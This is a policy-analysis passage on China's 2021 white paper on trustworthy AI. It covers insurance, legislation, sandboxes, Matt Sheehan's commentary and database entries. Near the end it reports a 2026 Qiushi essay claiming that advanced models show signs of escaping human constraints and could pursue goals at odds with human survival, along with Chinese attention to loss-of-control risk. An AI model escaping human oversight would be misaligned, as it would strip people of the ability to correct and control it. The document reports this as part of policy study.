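CAICT and JD wanted insurers to offer commercial policies for AI, so that someone harmed by a system could be compensated before anyone had decided who was to blame. No AI insurance product can be linked to the white paper, and CAICT seems to have dropped the idea. Its 2022 discussion of trustworthy AI covers standards, tests and pledges, but not insurance. The January 2026 report mentions insurance only as a business that uses AI, for example to settle claims. Yet CAICT still describes responsibility for accidents with medical AI as unclear, a problem that insurance was meant to ease.

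The state of testing may be part of the explanation. Suppose the bank's model decides on 100,000 loan applications a year, and each wrongful refusal costs 2,000 yuan in compensation. If the model wrongly refuses one applicant in 1,000, an insurer should expect to pay 200,000 yuan a year. If it wrongly refuses one in 200, the expected payout rises to 1 million yuan. A premium of 400,000 yuan would more than cover the first amount but fall 600,000 yuan short of the second, and the insurer can't tell which case it faces from a certificate that gives only a grade.

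Many AI failures can also happen at once. Most car accidents have little to do with each other, so a motor insurer can rely on averages. But if fifty banks use the same model and an update makes it worse, all fifty may claim at the same time. Published failure rates would help an insurer set a price for one bank, but the insurer would still need large reserves or a cap on its total payments.

### Legislation, pilots and sandboxes

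CAICT and JD asked the government to speed up AI legislation in July 2021. More than five years later, on 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026).

In the meantime the government regulated particular uses of AI. CAICT describes a system in which companies register their algorithms and undergo safety assessments, while regulators run campaigns against specific abuses. Recommendation algorithms and generative AI have separate rules, and in January 2026 the internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots that act as companions. This approach lets regulators respond quickly to a new product, but a company whose system falls under several sets of rules has to work out how they fit together.

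The white paper probably did not shape the earliest of these rules. The internet regulator published its draft on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, only weeks after the white paper came out. The Personal Information Protection Law took effect that November, but drafting had begun well before July. The white paper is more likely to have influenced the regulator's three-year road map for governing algorithms, also from 2021, which refers to algorithms being trustworthy. Sheehan thinks other ministries probably asked for additions of this kind. CAICT's ideas could have reached the road map through MIIT, one of the nine bodies that signed it with the regulator, but this is informed guesswork.

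Face recognition is a clearer example of a subject that moved from voluntary certificates to law. The Cyberspace Administration of China and Ministry of Public Security's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* require facial data to stay on the device that collected it and not be sent over the internet. Apps and websites must also give people another way to prove their identity when they log in. The measures took effect on 1 June 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *China* (2025). Unlike CAICT's certificates, they are mandatory. However, they apparently don't restrict face recognition for research or for training AI models, so they would do little about a company that mainly wanted users' faces as training data.

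The law has also strengthened the role of outside checks in data protection. MLex's *China certifies 13 institutions to conduct personal-data compliance audits* (2025) reports that CAICT was among the first 13 institutions certified to audit how companies handle personal information. Such an audit could cover much of what the white paper meant by data protection, but it would not establish whether a bank's model was fair or whether its decisions could be explained.

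MIIT has been more directly involved in ethics rules. In August 2025, it and other ministries published draft measures on ethics reviews for AI. The draft would require reviews of activities that may endanger human health, human dignity or public order, among other things, according to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET*. This is closer to the white paper's advice that experts examine a system's design before a company builds it, though Sheehan notes that the science ministry was already calling for review committees in July 2021, the same month as the white paper.

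CAICT has also worked on which AI systems need the strictest rules, a question that a general AI law would have to answer. In 2022 it complained that laws and drafts in China and abroad called for grading AI systems but gave no workable method. It proposed sorting systems by autonomy (whether they assist people, share decisions with them or act alone) and then placing each type in one of three levels of risk. The bank's model would change type if the bank stopped using it to advise loan officers and let it refuse applicants by itself. The 2026 report describes a similar scheme for finance, which combines four levels of autonomy with a rating for the danger to customers' money, the institution's money and the market. That scheme is so far an industry experiment rather than law, and CAICT's AI institute co-wrote the study behind it, so CAICT was again developing its own ideas.

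China already had AI pilots, at least in name, when CAICT and JD asked for them. By April 2022 the science ministry had approved 15 pilot zones for AI in cities such as Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. CAICT lists these zones among measures to spread the use of AI and does not mention them in its chapter on governance, so they are weak evidence that the government was testing rules there. Shenzhen came closer to a legal experiment with a draft local regulation on the AI industry in July 2021, but that was too early for the white paper to have prompted it.

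In a regulatory sandbox, a company may try a new product on a limited number of customers under supervision, while the regulator relaxes some of the usual rules. The bank might let its model decide on 500 small loans while an official watches, and promise to compensate anyone wrongly refused. The regulator could then write its rules with some idea of how the model behaves. CAICT's January 2026 report uses "sandbox" to mean a controlled environment for testing a model or checking a company's safety claims. Such tests could reveal a fault in the bank's model, but they would not show legislators whether a proposed rule works.

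## How readers abroad judged the paper

Few people outside China wrote about the white paper, and most of their commentary derives from two short readings. Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, reviewed it for the think tank MacroPolo on 18 August 2021 and discussed it again for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in January 2022. CSET finished its translation a week after Sheehan's first review and put a one-paragraph summary above the text.

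Sheehan thought the emphasis on testing was one of the white paper's most promising features, but CSET's summary doesn't mention tests or standards. It covers legislation, insurance, privacy techniques and caution about artificial general intelligence. CAICT went on to work on tests and standards, and seems to have dropped insurance.

### A familiar definition

In his first review, Sheehan found the five requirements very similar to foreign ones. They almost exactly matched a framework that the consulting firm Deloitte published in 2020, and they were close to the OECD's definition of trustworthy AI. Sheehan took this as a sign that foreign ideas were reaching Chinese policymakers. He also pointed to the white paper's section on dozens of foreign initiatives, including White House executive orders, European regulations and projects at IBM and the Linux Foundation.

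The match with Deloitte is weaker evidence of foreign influence than it looks, because AIIA's pledge had already used the five headings in 2019. The paper's review of foreign initiatives is better evidence, because it shows the authors followed the debate abroad.

Sheehan concluded from this that Americans who criticize China's use of AI rarely get a hearing there, but that Chinese policy specialists follow foreign debates about surveillance, privacy and safety and absorb some of the arguments. He expected little from this indirect influence and thought it unlikely to curb many of the worst human rights violations involving AI.

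Sheehan was more hopeful about testing. CAICT had invited companies to submit products to its first official "Trustworthy AI Evaluation" in April 2021, three months before the white paper came out. Sheehan expected the tests to be crude at first and improve with time. He hoped that benchmarks like the ImageNet Challenge, an image-recognition contest that gave researchers a common score to beat, could speed up work on robustness and explainability.

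The comparison with ImageNet works better for robustness than for explanations. ImageNet had a correct label for every picture, and testers can count how many attacks succeed, but nobody has a set of correct answers for judging explanations. Researchers could also see each other's ImageNet scores, whereas SenseTime's certificate from CAICT came with only a grade, from which a rival can't learn much.

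### CAICT among the regulators

Sheehan, at Carnegie, compared CAICT's approach with those of two more powerful bodies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, wrote rules for particular uses of AI. In its 2021 draft rules on recommendation algorithms, it told companies to "vigorously disseminate positive energy", but it also required them to explain decisions that harmed users' interests and offer a remedy. The Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical guidelines and mostly left companies and researchers to supervise themselves. CAICT was working on ways to measure and certify AI systems.

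Sheehan thought the CAC was in the strongest position because it had the most mature approach and the most political weight. But he expected it to need help, because a rule that companies must explain their algorithms is hard to enforce until someone decides what counts as an explanation. He thought the tools or certificates for this would probably come from CAICT. He also thought MIIT might gain a larger role once regulation spread from the internet to self-driving cars and medicine.

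Much of this forecast has held up. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a 2026 guide to the Chinese bureaucracy, Sheehan calls the CAC "the regulator" and MIIT "tech support". MIIT co-signs the CAC's AI rules and does much of the technical work behind them, partly through CAICT.

However, Sheehan recommends the CAC and its subordinate organizations, not MIIT, as the best counterpart for American officials who want to discuss mandatory testing of advanced models. The CAC makes companies register their models and test them before release. For most of the past five years it concentrated on political content, though it has recently turned to other risks, such as cyberattacks and psychological harm. Sheehan was right in 2021 that testing would become central in China, but the compulsory tests developed mainly under the CAC rather than CAICT, and at first for a different purpose.

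### Fig leaves, rents and borrowed words

Sheehan wrote that China's record of using AI for mass surveillance made it tempting to dismiss the new policy documents as a fig leaf. The white paper gives this objection some support, because none of its four cases of AI risk involves surveillance by the Chinese state. Three are American, and the fourth concerns a private Chinese app.

The five requirements wouldn't necessarily prevent such surveillance either. A police force could use a face recognition system that is accurate, hard to fool, well documented and equally reliable for every ethnic group, and still use it to track people who have done nothing wrong. Better engineering might even make the tracking more effective.

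Sheehan replied that dismissing the documents would mean overlooking rules that change what companies do and that matter to foreign competitors and governments. He gave the example of arms control, where negotiators may need to know how Chinese engineers judge whether a system is reliable. This is a good reason to study the white paper, but it doesn't address the complaint about surveillance, because a serious guide for companies can still be of little use to people the state is watching.

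Biometric Update's *Chinese regulators vying to be the hub of control over AI* objected that Sheehan had played down the Communist Party's influence over industry. It called CAICT roughly equivalent to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but argued that all Chinese regulation mainly serves to strengthen the party. Sheehan's 2026 guide is more explicit about the party's role, saying that real political power lies with the party, including its committees inside state bodies. That makes CAICT look less independent, but it doesn't show whether a particular test is any good.

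Sheehan himself raised the danger of rent-seeking, which here would mean officials or testers gaining money or influence from a certificate that does little to make AI safer. CAICT has an obvious opportunity to do this, because it helped write the white paper that recommends outside testing and also provides such testing.

However, Sheehan argued that rigorous certification could speed up research on explaining algorithms. He did not say which outcome was more likely and gave no evidence that CAICT had abused its position. Without published failure rates, the question is still hard to settle.

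Two documents can name the same principle in similar words but require different things. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), a comparison of Chinese and EU principles for AI, found that the EU says development "must be fair", while under the Chinese principles developers should eliminate prejudice "as much as possible". The EU also requires transparency, while the Chinese principles call for continuously improving it. A developer who slightly reduced discrimination could claim to have followed the Chinese wording but not the European one.

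The comparison concerns general ethical principles, so it doesn't show that the white paper is equally lenient. Its procedure for companies is more specific, and a missing log is easy to spot. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* also concludes that the Chinese and European principles share universal values and complement each other.

Chinese organizations may also have strategic reasons for using a shared vocabulary. MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* interprets an earlier white paper, published by CESI in 2018, as reflecting the government's wish to use technical standards to influence AI governance at home and abroad. Familiar terms should make it easier for Chinese organizations to help write international standards, whether or not they mean what they write.

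Later pledges are better evidence of the gap between words and practice. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, CAICT and AIIA's AI Safety Commitments closely resemble the promises that developers from around the world made at the AI summit in Seoul. None of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul promises had fulfilled them when the article appeared in 2025. DeepSeek signed the Chinese commitments in 2024 but was not among the signatories of a second round the next year.

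AI Frontiers adds that compliance with the Seoul promises was uneven worldwide, not only among Chinese companies. It also describes some convergence in practice. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, used software from Britain's AI Security Institute to test the risks from advanced models, and its published tests resembled American and British work in subject and method. These tests are stronger evidence of common ground than a matching list of principles, but they come from one laboratory and have no clear connection to the white paper.

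### Did the ministry take it up?

In January 2022, Sheehan suggested judging the momentum of CAICT's approach by whether MIIT's leaders issued their own policy document on trustworthy AI. He wrote that such a document would be a strong sign of support within the bureaucracy. People often took CAICT to represent the ministry's views, but the ministry's leaders had not yet issued one.

The 2024 guidelines on AI standards from MIIT and its co-authors partly meet this test. They cover most of the white paper's subjects under the heading "safety and governance", but they don't use the phrase "trustworthy AI" and give these subjects only a small part in a plan for the whole industry.

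The word "trustworthy" appears in later Chinese rules on AI ethics reviews. CADE's *China issues guideline on ethics review for artificial intelligence* describes a trial framework from MIIT and other departments, under which reviewers examine training data and model design. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* quotes an article that requires organizations to ensure "controllable and trustworthy artificial intelligence".

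These rules resemble the document Sheehan was waiting for, but they list "controllable and trustworthy" as only one of seven principles, next to fairness, transparency and privacy, whereas the white paper treats those three as parts of trustworthy AI. The idea of ethics reviews also came from the science ministry's side of Sheehan's comparison, and Sheehan notes that MIIT took over the lead only when the reviews became a regulation. MIIT has therefore made policy on most of the white paper's subjects, but it hasn't adopted trustworthy AI as a programme of its own.

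### What "cautious" meant

CSET says the white paper recommends "taking a cautious approach" to research on AGI. The paper called for early research on how to make AGI trustworthy, and for exploring ways to develop it at the same time. "Cautious" fairly describes the first part of that advice but not the second, so a reader might wrongly conclude that CAICT and JD wanted the research to slow down.

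The white paper illustrates everyday risks, such as a car that fails to recognize a pedestrian or an app that misuses photographs of faces, but the summary could make it look like an early Chinese warning about AGI. Years later, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a major Chinese state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

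A much stronger warning appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In an essay on the challenges of global AI governance, Qing Yuan wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *Trump on superintelligence*, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs adds that some may read the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

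Like the white paper, the essay raises concerns about AI but supports its development. Qing Yuan wants AI to remain under human control at all times and industry to have room to experiment, and doesn't ask anyone to slow down. The essay also calls for faster research on "trustworthy AI", which it lists with deepfake detection and other technical tools for governance. *Qiushi*'s shortened version, published on 27 November as "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", keeps the warning but drops these proposals, so it is more pessimistic than the full essay.

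Nothing suggests that the 2021 white paper led to the *Qiushi* essay. Qing Yuan doesn't mention it, and "trustworthy AI" was a common phrase long before 2026. More recent developments may also have influenced the essay. According to Sheehan, a framework published in 2025 by two organizations under the CAC pays significant attention to loss of human control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that warnings from Anthropic's researchers had drawn attention in China, where policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks.

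### In databases and scholarship

Many people today probably find the white paper through a policy database. The OECD's entry, *White Paper on Trustworthy AI* (2025), correctly calls it non-binding. But the entry names MIIT as the responsible organization, which suggests that the ministry's leaders had endorsed the recommendations. Sheehan was still waiting for that endorsement six months after publication. The entry also lists the white paper as "active", although it was a single report and CAICT has since organized its advice under other headings.

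The OECD's description of the white paper repeats the first sentence of CSET's summary almost word for word, including the phrase "The following White Paper", even though the paper doesn't follow the description. Its list of objectives comes from CSET's translation of the preface. The OECD entry is therefore not independent support for CSET's assessment.

Digital Policy Alert classifies the white paper as a "design requirement" from the central government and gives its status as "adopted". Here "adopted" seems to mean only "published", because the entry describes a think tank publishing guidance and its timeline lists only the publication. A company's lawyer could easily misread the classification and status as evidence that China had imposed a rule on AI developers in July 2021.

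The database also uses the word "adopted" for the 2024 standards guidelines, which came from government bodies and set targets for the whole industry. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted CAC Guidelines for the Construction of a National Comprehensive Standardisation System* credits them to the CAC, although MIIT is the first of the four authors. A researcher who counted "adopted" measures to gauge how strictly China regulates AI would give a think tank's advice the same weight as a government plan, and might also credit the plan to the wrong body.

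Scholars writing in English seem to have paid the white paper little attention. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) lists it in a table of national documents on AI, below AIIA's 2019 pledge, which has five nearly identical principles, but does not assess it. Apart from Sheehan's two articles, there appears to be no detailed foreign critique of the white paper, and neither article examines its technical advice closely enough to judge whether following it would make a company's system safer.
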